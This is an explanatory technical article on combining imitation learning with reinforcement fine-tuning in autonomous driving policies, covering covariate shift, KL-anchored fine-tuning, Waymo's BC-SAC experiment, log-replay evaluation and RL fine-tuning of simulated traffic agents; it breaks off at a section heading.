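# Reinforcement learning after imitation in driving policies: what fine-tuning changes, how it is tested on unseen scenes, and when it stops driving like people

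## How driving policies learn from recordings and from rewards

A driving policy is a function that maps what a vehicle observes to an action, a planned path or a probability distribution over these. The observations may be camera images or a processed list of lanes, vehicles and traffic lights. Many developers train such policies in two stages. The policy first learns to reproduce recorded human driving, which is called imitation learning. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the policy then drives, usually in simulation, and further training raises its score for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress along the route. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the second stage under the wider name of post-training, which also includes methods that learn from a stronger teacher policy or from comparisons between pairs of drives.

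A policy can learn a lot from recordings about how people drive, but very little about crashes. Fine-tuning uses a reward that explicitly defines what counts as a crash. Because this reward contains almost no information about how people drive, fine-tuning can make the policy safer but also less like a human driver.

The unit of data in this field is the scene. A scene is a recorded stretch of driving, usually 8 to 20 seconds long, with its map and road users. Researchers fit the policy on training scenes and use validation scenes to choose among its versions and settings. They keep test scenes out of both steps, so the test score estimates how well the finished policy handles scenes that weren't used to develop it.

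### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which is supervised prediction of the recorded action. The data are pairs of a situation s and the action a that the human driver took in it. The policy, written π(a | s), gives each possible action a probability, and training adjusts its parameters to maximise

average over recorded pairs of log π(a | s).

The logarithm heavily penalises giving the recorded action a very low probability. A frame in which the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.7 to the average; at 0.05 it contributes −3.0, and at 0.001 it contributes −6.9. Driving logs do not always contain the actions. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) had only the car's recorded positions for *Imitation Is Not Enough*, the first large experiment to combine imitation and reward on real driving data, so they computed the steering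 and acceleration that would have produced those positions at each step. Training for policies that output a path of future points often minimises the distance between predicted and recorded points instead.

Neither objective measures outcomes. A distance loss penalizes a path that runs 30 cm too close to a parked lorry exactly as much as one that runs 30 cm too far from it. Similarly, Yang and colleagues note that two paths can be equally far from the recorded one even though the first brakes and accelerates harshly and the second is smooth.

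### Covariate shift

Behaviour cloning trains a policy in open loop. It scores the policy's prediction in a recorded situation, and the next situation also comes from the recording, whatever the policy predicted. On the road, the policy runs in closed loop, where the car executes its actions and those actions affect the next situation.

Covariate shift is the mismatch between the situations in a policy's training data and those that the policy's own actions lead it into. For example, a car might drift 20 cm to the left of its lane centre and point 1° to the left. Human drivers correct such errors early, so the recordings may contain few frames like this one for the policy to learn from. If the policy holds the wheel straight, as it would in the centre of the lane, a car travelling at 15 m/s moves another 26 cm to the left every second. In a 3.5 m lane, the wheels of a 1.9 m wide car reach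 the line after about 2.3 seconds. Each frame on the way is further from the training data than the one before, so the policy's later errors are likely to be larger than its first. An open-loop test cannot reveal covariate shift, because it puts the car back on the human path at every frame.

Current models handle the lane-keeping case better than this account suggests. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested seven policies on turns in simulators that rebuild camera views from real recordings. When the car was released half a metre to one side, 25 m before a junction, the policies removed between half and four fifths of the offset before reaching it. They had more trouble inside the junction. One model's plans were more than a metre off the human path, two seconds ahead, on 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human driver's poses, and on 12% when it planned from poses it had driven itself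 into. Small heading errors mattered most. In experiments on three of the policies, rotating the car 4° at the junction entry, towards the policy's weaker side, made it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed. A sideways shift of 5 cm made it fail 1 run in 176. So the 20 cm offset in the example may be less dangerous than the 1° heading error that goes with it, at least where the road bends.

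How fast can such errors grow? Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classical answer, a bound that rises with the square of the number of steps. Its conditions are as follows. The task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert visits. Then

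expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε.

One factor of T is the number of steps at which the policy can make its first mistake, and the other is the number of steps that mistake can spoil. If a policy decides ten times a second and makes a mistake on one step in a thousand, its mistakes can spoil, on average, up to 10 of the 100 steps in a 10-second drive and up to 40 of the 200 steps in a 20-second drive. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

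*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems in which the worst case does occur and a policy's total loss grows with the square of T, the number of time steps. It also shows that the loss grows only in proportion to T if the policy keeps its error rate at ε in the situations it reaches itself, and if the expert can recover from any single wrong action with only a small, fixed increase in loss. An expert can recover this way on an empty straight road, but not after the car has pulled out in front of a lorry. The paper's algorithm, DAgger, addresses the error rate by letting the policy drive, having the expert label the situations it reached with the correct action, and repeating the training on the enlarged data. In driving, it is difficult to find an expert who can label that many situations.

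Later theory has identified conditions under which error grows more slowly and others under which it grows faster. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the error from cloning with the log-probability objective need grow only linearly with the number of steps when the expert is deterministic, the model class contains the expert's policy, and the same parameters serve every time step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that such results assume a learner that can match the expert's action exactly, which is not feasible for a quantity like a steering angle. For continuous actions, they construct problems in which a smooth, deterministic imitator's error is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the expert's data, even though the physical system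 damps disturbances. This exponential growth disappears when the expert's data spread widely enough around the usual path. In their simulations, it was also much weaker for policies that commit to several actions at once. Real recordings and policies only partly satisfy the assumptions of either theorem, so how quickly a cloned car goes wrong in traffic has to be measured in closed-loop tests.

### Reward, return and closed-loop training

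Reinforcement learning replaces the recorded action with a number as the source of instruction. The reward scores one step: for instance −1 for a collision, −1 for leaving the road and a small positive amount for each metre of route. The return adds up the rewards from a given step onwards and discounts the later ones,

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ lies slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collision three seconds ahead lowers the return of the present action by 0.74. The penalty thus reaches the action that made the collision unavoidable, and not only the step of the impact. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

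In closed-loop training, the policy earns its return by driving in a simulator, and the training data come from the situations its actions lead to. The survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* presents this as the remedy for the mismatch in behaviour cloning. Training now includes frames from the drifting car at 20, 46 and 72 cm from the centre, and attempts that steer back score better than those that do not. But the result depends on the reward. Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a lane change looks natural or a car yields at the right moment, and the reward is the optimiser's only source of information about such things.

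A common algorithm for the second stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced for reinforcement learning in general in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In each round, the current policy drives a batch of episodes, while an estimator trained alongside it predicts the return from each situation. An action's advantage is the return that followed it minus the predicted return. PPO then passes over the batch several times, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of those with a negative one. A large change to the policy is risky because the batch reflects only the policy that collected it. PPO therefore takes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to raise it beyond 1.2 if the advantage is positive, or to lower it beyond 0.8 if the advantage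 is negative. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the algorithm averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any limit.

### Traffic that repeats the recording

A simulator also has to move the other road users. In log replay, they repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the tested vehicle. Lu and colleagues used log replay for both training and testing because it takes little compute and uses only movements that real road users made.

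Replayed traffic is realistic only while the tested car stays near the recorded one. Suppose the human driver in the log held 50 km/h and the policy slows down for a pedestrian at the kerb. The replayed car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the policy's car, where a real driver would have braked. The error can also make the policy look better than it is. If a driver in the log slowed to let the human merge, the replayed car slows at the same moment even if the policy has hung back or cuts in rudely. Evaluators deal with part of the problem by counting only at-fault collisions, which are those caused by the tested car's own actions. This avoids blaming the policy for collisions it didn't cause, but it doesn't correct for replayed cars that make way when a real driver might not.

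*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, warns that a closed-loop simulation "quickly diverges" once the planner acts differently from the log. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) collects test cases where departing from the log causes a collision or near-collision if the other drivers replay their recorded motion, but would not if they reacted reasonably. Simulated traffic can instead react to the planner. In nuPlan, cars can follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists stay unreactive because the developers found their behaviour too hard to model.

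Log replay is still defensible for some purposes. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its system among reactive road users but tests it among replayed ones, so that the score does not depend on the quality of the traffic model. In *DriveMLP* (2026), the reward includes the distance to the recorded human path, which would no longer be a meaningful reference if the surrounding traffic had departed from the recording. Lu and colleagues used scenes of only 10 seconds and an imitation term that discourages large departures from the log as safeguards. These approaches work best when the policy still drives roughly as the human did, because replayed traffic becomes less reliable the more fine-tuning changes the policy.

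### The KL penalty

Fine-tuning on reward alone can carry a policy a long way from its starting point. This movement is called policy drift, whether or not the result is better. To limit it, researchers often freeze a copy of the imitation-trained policy as a reference policy, or anchor, and subtract a cost for departing from it. The training objective becomes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

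where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over actions drawn from the new policy, of log[π(a) / π_ref(a)]. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price of drift.

For a single decision the best policy has an exact form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives for language models. Multiply each reference probability by exp(reward / β), and call the sum of the products Z. The objective then equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the set of products divided by Z. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best when π equals π*. Hence

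new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β).

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

An invented example shows how much β matters. A car is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, and the reference policy, trained on human drivers, mostly waits. The reward increases as the car makes progress.

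| Action | Reference probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.70 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Creep forward | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Thread the gap | 0.05 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.84 |

With β = 1 the products are 0.70, 0.31 and 0.14, and the car takes the gap 12% of the time. With β = 0.2 the factor for the gap is e⁵, about 148, and the car takes it 84% of the time. The divergence from the reference policy rises from 0.04 to 2.12. The car now usually makes a manoeuvre that the human-trained policy chose once in twenty decisions, even though the objective still penalises departures from that policy. Only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula, so multiplying every reward by five has the same effect as cutting β from 1 to 0.2, and a value of β is uninformative without the scale of the rewards.

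An action with zero reference probability stays at zero, however large its reward, because the formula multiplies by the reference probability. Neural networks seldom output an exact zero, but very small probabilities behave almost the same way. If the example had included a fourth action with a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, its new probability at β = 0.2 would still be about 2 in 100,000. Training on sampled drives adds a practical obstacle, because the policy must try an action before any reward can reinforce it. This kind of fine-tuning is therefore good at changing how often the policy takes actions it already learned by imitation, but poor at finding actions that were missing from the recordings.

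When the method is applied to a whole drive instead of one decision, the value of an action includes everything that follows, so the expected return replaces the reward. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the corresponding problem for control, with a policy of the same exponential form in each state. The penalty also applies in the situations that the new policy reaches. Because the reference policy was trained by imitation, it may be a poor guide in situations far from the recordings.

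PPO limits each update by comparing the policy with its version from the latest batch. That version changes during training, so small changes can add up and the limit does not replace the anchor. For example, ten updates that each raise an action's probability by 20% multiply it by about six.

### What "human-like" can mean

Lu and colleagues write that their method improves safety without making behaviour less human-like. Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) write in *OPTED* that their method stays closer to the human prior than direct reinforcement fine-tuning does. Such claims can refer to at least three different properties, and a policy may have one without the others.

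The easiest measure to compute is how closely the policy follows the path the human took. Average displacement error (ADE) is the average distance between the policy's path and the recorded path at matching moments, and minADE is the lowest ADE among several sampled paths. Da Col and colleagues report ADE for their camera-based policies. ADE counts any difference from the one recorded drive as error, even when the policy's driving is reasonable. For example, a car that follows the recorded path at 10 m/s but sets off two seconds later stays 20 m behind the human, although its driving would look normal to other people on the road.

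Statistical similarity compares how often the policy and people brake hard, how fast they take bends and what gaps they leave, across many drives instead of path by path. Lu and colleagues found that a policy trained on reward alone swerved and changed speed abruptly because it chose extreme steering and acceleration values more often than the drivers in the logs did. The policy that also had an imitation term produced a distribution of actions similar to the logs. This kind of comparison does not penalize the late start at the junction. It can also miss a policy that brakes hard as often as people do but in the wrong places. The KL penalty is stricter here because it compares probabilities in each situation, but it measures the policy against the imitation-trained model rather than the people that model copied.

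Predictability is whether other road users, such as the driver behind or a pedestrian at the kerb, can tell what the car is about to do. Lu and colleagues are referring to this property when they warn that a policy trained on reward alone may be technically safe yet struggle to make progress where it must coordinate with others and follow driving conventions. Of the three properties, predictability matters most for safety on real roads and is the hardest to measure. Log replay cannot measure it, because replayed drivers repeat their recorded movements and do not anticipate what the policy will do.

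## Waymo's 2022 experiment: imitation and reward trained together

In December 2022 Lu and colleagues, a team from Waymo, Google and UC Berkeley, published a method called BC-SAC, short for behaviour-cloned soft actor-critic. It trains one policy on imitation and reward together, switching between copying recorded actions and raising a reward, whereas most later systems fine-tune a policy after its imitation training is finished. BC-SAC therefore has no frozen reference policy and no KL penalty. Seeing what the reward changed requires comparing BC-SAC with policies that the team trained separately, on imitation alone or on reward alone.

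The team cut more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into 10-second scenes at 15 frames a second. The policy receives the positions of other vehicles, the map, the traffic lights and a route, and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. Other road users move as they did in the recorded drive.

### Soft actor-critic with a cloning term

The policy is trained to maximise

average over its own driving of [Q(s, a) + H(π(· | s))] + λ × average over recorded pairs of log π(a | s).

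Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards. H is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which is high when the policy spreads probability across many actions and low when it always picks the same one. The last term is the behaviour-cloning objective, weighted by λ.

Without that last term, the objective is soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced for robot control. The algorithm trains two networks together. The critic learns Q, and the actor is the policy itself. Whereas PPO needs a fresh batch of driving for every round, soft actor-critic stores each simulated step in a buffer and uses it many times. A stored step consists of a situation s, an action a, a reward r and the next situation s′. The critic adjusts Q(s, a) towards

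r + γ × [Q(s′, a′) − log π(a′ | s′)],

where a′ is an action that the current policy would choose in s′. An old step stays useful because the consequences of the action don't depend on which version of the policy took it. The actor then shifts probability towards actions with a high Q. The entropy bonus stops it from settling on one action too early, so it keeps trying alternatives.

Lu and colleagues set the discount γ to 0.92. If the simulator runs at 15 steps a second, the same rate as the logs, a penalty one second ahead gets 29% of its full weight, and one three seconds ahead gets 2%. The reward therefore mostly affects how the policy responds to events in the next second or so. The policy has to learn anything that needs earlier planning, such as getting into the correct lane before a junction, from imitation.

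The cloning term, unlike a KL penalty, pulls the policy towards the recorded drivers themselves, and only in recorded situations. Lu and colleagues present this as a strength because both signals guide the policy in familiar situations and the reward takes over in unfamiliar ones. But outside the recorded situations, no term in the objective directly favours human-like driving.

In practice, the team made eight reward updates and then one imitation update at half the learning rate, instead of adding the two signals together at each step. The team found these settings by grid search.

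### A reward for keeping one metre away

The reward has two parts, both in metres:

collision reward = min(d − 1, 0)

off-road reward = −1 − e, limited to the range from −2 to 0.

Here d is the distance to the nearest other vehicle, and e is the distance to the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. The 1 in each formula is an offset that starts the penalty one metre before contact or the road edge. The penalty per step is 0 for a car that passes a parked van at 1.2 m, 0.4 at 0.6 m, and 1 on contact. For the road edge, it is 0 when the car is one metre inside, 1 on the edge, and 2 one metre beyond it.

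On a smaller training set, Lu and colleagues found that this graded reward led to fewer failures than a plain −1 for each collision or off-road event. The short horizon may be one reason, since the policy receives a graded penalty while it still has time to steer away. Small offsets also helped, as did giving the two parts similar weight.

The reward does not account for progress, comfort, lane choice or traffic lights. A car standing still in the middle of an empty lane receives zero, the highest possible reward. The team left everything the reward omits to the imitation term.

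### The policies it was compared with

Two of the three comparison policies each use one component of BC-SAC, either behaviour cloning or soft actor-critic with the reward alone. The third is MGAIL (model-based generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains in closed loop but has no safety reward. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues had applied MGAIL to Waymo's data two months earlier in *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022).

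In MGAIL, the policy drives in the simulator while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's driving from recorded driving. The discriminator outputs a number D(s) near 1 for situations from the recordings and near 0 for situations the policy reached. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average of log D(s) over the situations it reaches, which makes its driving harder to tell from the recordings. Each simulator step is a formula with a known derivative, so training can calculate how a small change in steering now would alter D several steps later.

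MGAIL already avoids most of the collisions that occur with cloning. On 82,198 test scenes, Bronstein and colleagues measured collision rates of 4.60% for cloning, 1.20% for MGAIL and 0.77% for a mixture of the two. The recorded drives had a rate of 0.05% when played back in the same simulator.

Comparing cloning with MGAIL thus gives an idea of what closed-loop training adds, and comparing MGAIL with BC-SAC gives an idea of what an explicit reward adds. Neither comparison is fully controlled, because the policies also differ in other ways. The cloning policy chooses among 217 fixed combinations of steering and acceleration, BC-SAC draws from a bell curve over continuous values, and MGAIL has its own network design. Only the reward-only policy shares BC-SAC's network and settings.

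### Choosing the difficult scenes

Most recorded driving is uneventful. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) found in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* that about half the scenes in a random sample of Waymo's data had no other road user in motion. They trained a classifier to find the difficult scenes. Waymo routinely replays its recordings with planners that are still in development and flags collisions and near-misses. The classifier learned from 5,600 scenes in which such a planner caused a collision or near-miss and 80,000 in which it did not. Its input describes only the recorded scene and doesn't identify the planner. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, which is useful only for ranking scenes because it isn't a calibrated probability.

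The same study trained MGAIL planners on different tenths of the data. On ordinary test scenes, the planner trained on a random tenth collided in 1.50% of cases, the one trained on the hardest tenth in 1.23%, and the one trained on the easiest tenth in 4.15%. However, the hardest-tenth planner was no better than the random-tenth planner on easy scenes, and sometimes worse, and its progress along the route fell from 81% to 78% of the recorded distance.

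Lu and colleagues used the classifier's ranking to select the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of scenes for both training and testing. They describe their recordings as human driving, but the classifier study they cite for the data uses the broader term "expert", which in that study can mean a combination of human drivers and thoroughly tested planning software. If planning software drove some of the 100,000 miles, BC-SAC imitated some driving that was not human.

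### Failure rates

Training on the hardest 10% generally worked best, and Lu and colleagues focus on the policies trained that way. A scene counts as a failure if the car collides or leaves the road at least once. Each figure below is an average over three training runs. Route progress is the distance the policy covers across all scenes, as a share of the distance driven in the recordings.

| Policy | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Route progress |
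|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC (combined) | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

The paper's main result is a 38% reduction in failures on the hardest scenes, from MGAIL's 4.21% to 2.59%. That is roughly 31 failures instead of 51 in a test set of about 1,200 scenes. MGAIL's rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 points across its three runs, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. The failure rate was 3.2 points lower than with cloning, and MGAIL achieved about half of that reduction without any reward.

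The best-controlled comparison is between the reward-only policy and BC-SAC, which differ only in the imitation update. Adding that update cut the failure rate on the hardest scenes from 4.33% to 2.59%, halved it across all scenes, and raised route progress from 71% to 88%. Imitation therefore made the reward-trained policy safer as well as more like the recorded drivers.

Across all scenes, MGAIL failed less often than BC-SAC, at 2.45% compared with 2.81%. The paper's statement that BC-SAC "always performs best" comes from the caption of a chart that covers only the harder half of the scenes, and it is correct for those scenes.

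A gap of 0.36 points could be chance, since the standard deviations are 0.35 and 0.26. But when Lu and colleagues trained both methods on all scenes instead of the hardest 10%, the gap grew to 0.87 points (2.48% for MGAIL and 3.35% for BC-SAC), so too much practice on hard scenes can't be the whole explanation. The reward itself may be part of the problem. After training on all scenes, the reward-only policy failed more often on the full test set (6.66%) than on the hardest half (4.12%), while cloning failed less often (4.35% against 5.14%). However, the full test set comes from a different collection of drives than the ranked sets, which complicates this comparison. The results support the claim that a reward helps in dangerous scenes, but they don't show that it helps in ordinary driving, which makes up most of a fleet's mileage.

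### How the combined policy drives

For every 100 m the recorded driver covered, BC-SAC covered about 88 m, MGAIL 97 m and the reward-only policy 71 m. BC-SAC's caution may come partly from the choice of training scenes. Its progress was 95% after training on all scenes and 75% after training on the hardest 1%, although both figures varied a lot between runs. Driving slowly also gives the car more time to stay clear of other vehicles, and the reward does not penalize arriving late.

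Lu and colleagues also sorted 80 failures from the hardest 1% and 10% of scenes by type, 40 for each policy.

| Type of failure | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clips an object at its side | 8 | 16 |
| Drives into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Leaves the road | 2 | 8 |
| Runs a red light and collides | 1 | 2 |
| Collides after a bad merge or entering another lane | 7 | 0 |
| Is hit after diverging from the log | 15 | 6 |

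The two policies fail at different rates, so these counts understate how much BC-SAC improved and overstate how much it got worse. As a rough correction, we can multiply each policy's shares by its failure rate on the hardest 1% of scenes. The first four types then fall from about 3.6% of those scenes with MGAIL to 1.2% with BC-SAC, while the last two rise from about 0.6% to 1.4%. With only 40 failures per policy, these are loose estimates, but they suggest that the reward greatly reduced clipping and leaving the road, while BC-SAC had more trouble with lane position and with cars that moved as if it were somewhere else.

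The bad-lane failures, in which the car entered the wrong lane or merged badly, are easier to attribute to the policy. The reward has no term for lanes, and its short horizon gives the policy little incentive to prepare for a merge. MGAIL had no such failures, perhaps because its discriminator can penalise any position on the road that is unusual in the recordings.

### Who caused the 15 collisions?

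Lu and colleagues attribute these 15 collisions to divergence from the log, and some of them would probably not have happened if the other drivers had been able to react. The earlier MGAIL study by Bronstein and colleagues gives some idea of how many. They tested their planner in 4,406 busy scenes, on routes that the recorded car had not taken. The planner collided in 14.09% of the scenes with replayed traffic, and in 7.27% when a learned driver model controlled the eight nearest road users so that they could react.

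So about half the collisions disappeared once the traffic could react. If the same held for BC-SAC, seven or eight of its 15 collisions would remain. The comparison is loose, though, because a planner on a different route has to leave the recorded path, whereas BC-SAC was following the recorded route and still ended up in the way. Reactive traffic also biases the test by hiding some bad driving. If the car slows for no reason, a simulated driver can brake hard and prevent a collision.

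BC-SAC and MGAIL both drove among replayed traffic, so replay alone also can't explain why BC-SAC has 15 such failures and MGAIL only 6. The difference must come mainly from how they drove. One of the paper's examples shows a likely mechanism. The reward-only policy slows down in an intersection and the car behind runs into it, while BC-SAC keeps its speed and gets through. BC-SAC is also slower than the recorded drivers, but by less than the reward-only policy is.

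The 15 collisions are therefore better evidence of unusual driving than of real crashes. Counting only at-fault collisions would remove them and, by the same rough arithmetic, raise BC-SAC's advantage over MGAIL on the hardest scenes from 38% to about 55%. That would be a fairer measure of blame, but it would leave out the clearest sign that the reward had changed how the car drives in traffic.

### Steering, acceleration and the weight on imitation

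BC-SAC looks close to human on another measure. Its steering and acceleration values had roughly the same distribution as those in the logs, whereas the reward-only policy swerved and changed speed abruptly. Despite this match, BC-SAC covered 12% less distance and merged badly.

Lu and colleagues also varied the weight on imitation. Failures were lowest at an intermediate weight and rose when either imitation or reward dominated. The poor result of the reward-only policy fits this pattern. They had to find the best weight by trial and error, which they list as a limitation.

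In another test, the researchers added a reward for progress. A small reward made the policy cover noticeably more of the route without much loss of safety, but a large one made its driving worse. The 88% in the main results is therefore partly due to the lack of a reward for progress, and is not a fixed consequence of combining imitation with reward.

### When the human saw more than the policy

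Lu and colleagues argue that a reward helps a policy that already has good examples to copy because imitation alone suffers from covariate shift and doesn't explicitly penalize collisions. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) proposes another reason, the imitation gap, which arises when the demonstrator could see more than the learner can. The paper's example is a car driving in fog after learning from recordings made in clear weather. The recorded driver kept up speed because the road ahead was visible. In fog the car should slow down, but no recording shows this, so a perfect copy of the driver would be dangerous.

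They first isolated the effect in a maze. The expert could always see the goal, while the learner could see only its immediate surroundings. The learner needed to explore, but the expert never explored, so cloning levelled off below the best possible score. When expert and learner had the same view, whether wide or narrow, cloning reached the best score quickly.

The driving experiment used Waymax, a simulator that replays scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Grislain and colleagues narrowed the policy's view or added noise to it, then compared cloning alone with cloning combined with PPO. The reward was −1 for each step in a collision and −1 for each step off the road. In the combined loss, the reward part had a weight of 0.05 and the cloning part had a weight of 1.

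With the full view, the share of the 44,097 test scenes with a collision fell from 22.2% to 21.2%, and the share with an off-road event fell from 7.8% to 6.7%. The policy also stayed slightly closer to the recorded path. These gains are much smaller than BC-SAC's, although the starting point was much weaker. When the policy could see only four metres ahead in a 120° cone, it spent 3.7% of its time in collision instead of 5.7%, and 1.1% off the road instead of 2.4%. Its average distance from the human path grew from 4.19 to 4.60. It had learned to brake hard when something entered its view, whereas human drivers had seen the obstacle earlier and slowed gently. The share of scenes with any collision barely changed, at 24.7% compared with 25.2%.

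The cone result shows a case where driving less like the recorded human is the right response, but it doesn't establish that the imitation gap explains BC-SAC's gains. The reward also helped when the policy had the full view. The imitation gap could explain that gain, since human drivers have information that the sensors miss, such as the sound of a horn, but so could closed-loop training alone. The experiment didn't include a closed-loop imitation policy, such as MGAIL, to separate the two explanations.

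### Four training methods on one network

*DriveMLP*, a more controlled comparison from October 2026, trains the same small network of about 2.3 million parameters in four ways on the nuPlan benchmark. The first is behaviour cloning. The second is AIRL, a relative of MGAIL that learns a reward by comparing the policy's drives with recorded ones. The third alternates imitation and reward updates as BC-SAC does, again with a ratio of eight, but uses PPO.

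The fourth, expert-guided reinforcement learning (EGRL), turns imitation itself into the reward. At each step the policy earns

0.7 × exp(−δ / 3κ) + 0.3 × exp(−Δv / 4),

where δ is its distance from the point that the human had reached at that moment, κ is how far the human moved in the last step, and Δv is the difference in speed in metres per second. If the car is as far from the human's position as the human moved in that step, the first exponential is 0.72. A collision, a departure from the road or a large difference in speed ends the episode with a penalty of −1.

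The benchmark's overall score runs from 0 to 100 and covers safety, progress and comfort, among other things.

| Training method | Score among replayed traffic | Score among reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| AIRL | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Imitation and reward alternating | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| EGRL | 90.4 | 86.5 |

The way the last two methods use the recordings may explain their order. BC-SAC's cloning term applies only in recorded situations, while the EGRL reward applies wherever the car goes and so also favours returning to the human path after an error. EGRL's penalties also work as a simple safety reward, so the table doesn't show that imitation alone is enough. Without the rule that ends an episode at a collision, EGRL's score among replayed traffic fell from 90.4 to 80.1.

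The experiment has no policy trained on a safety reward alone, so it can't repeat the best-controlled comparison in the Waymo study. The paper also doesn't specify the reward used for the alternating method, which ran with the same learning rate, discount and batch size as EGRL. Those settings may not suit it. The cloning baseline is weak. The small cloned network scores 32.4 among reacting traffic, while PlanTF, an existing planner trained by open-loop imitation, scores 77.0. Applying EGRL to networks adapted from three strong imitation planners raised the networks' scores by 1.3 to 5.3 points. Those gains are a better guide to what EGRL adds to a good imitation policy than the 54-point gap in the table.

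Even with the human path as its reward, the EGRL policy didn't drive entirely like a person. In tests with replayed traffic, it scored higher than Diffusion Planner, a larger imitation-trained model, for avoiding at-fault collisions (97.3 against 96.2). But it scored lower for comfort (87.4 against 92.5) and for progress relative to the human (91.3 against 95.3). Its recorded failures include braking late, turning into the opposite lane, and waiting at a junction until the gap has closed.

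## Simulated traffic: pre-training a motion model, then fine-tuning it with reward

BC-SAC controlled one car while the other vehicles replayed their logged motion. In *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) applied a reward to every simulated road user. The team, mostly from Waymo, wanted simulated traffic that reacts to a planner under test, so its policy had to move cars, cyclists and pedestrians roughly as people would. Their method, unlike BC-SAC, added the reward only after imitation training had finished.

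Fine-tuning improved the policy a great deal. Most of the improvement came from training it in closed loop to match the recording, and very little came from penalising collisions. Supervised methods have since performed about as well without any reward.

### A model that moves every road user

Peng and colleagues started from MotionLM, a 2023 Waymo model that generates motion the way a language model generates text, by repeatedly choosing the next token from a fixed vocabulary. Each token is an acceleration from a 13 × 13 grid that covers up to 6 m/s² in either direction along two axes. An encoder network summarises the map, the traffic lights and one second of past movement. A decoder then chooses a token for each of up to 128 road users and computes their new positions from the accelerations. It repeats this until it has produced eight seconds of traffic.

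At every step the decoder takes in the earlier tokens of all road users, so a simulated driver can respond when the car ahead brakes. This lets the model train in traffic it generates itself, without a separate simulator.

### The training procedure

Training runs as follows.

1. In pre-training, the team works out which tokens reproduce each recorded movement. The model learns to give those tokens a high probability, always with the recorded history as its input. This is behaviour cloning, and it takes a million updates with 128 scenes each.
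2. In fine-tuning, the model receives only the first second of a scene. It samples tokens for everyone and continues from its own choices. One such simulated continuation is a rollout.
3. Each road user receives a reward at each step:

   reward = −(distance in metres to its recorded position) − λ × (1 if it overlaps another road user, otherwise 0).

4. The team computes the return from each step with a discount γ of 0.95, subtracts the average return of the whole batch and divides by the standard deviation.
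5. An update then increases the average of log π(a | o) × normalised return, where o is what the model has observed and a is the token it sampled. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for another million updates.

The last step uses REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Its objective resembles behaviour cloning, except that the actions are the model's own and the return determines how strongly each one is encouraged or discouraged. Unlike PPO, it has no critic and no limit on the size of an update. It therefore compares each return with an average rather than with the return expected in that situation. A parked car has a return near zero whatever happens around it, which is better than average, so training encourages its actions. In a difficult merge, even the best available action may have a below-average return, and training would then discourage it.

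The distance term keeps the policy close to the recorded drive. There is no KL penalty or frozen reference policy to tie it to an earlier version of itself. Like the EGRL reward in *DriveMLP*, the distance term applies wherever the policy goes. In the main experiments λ was 2, so a step in collision was penalised as much as a step two metres from the recorded position.

### The sim-agents realism score

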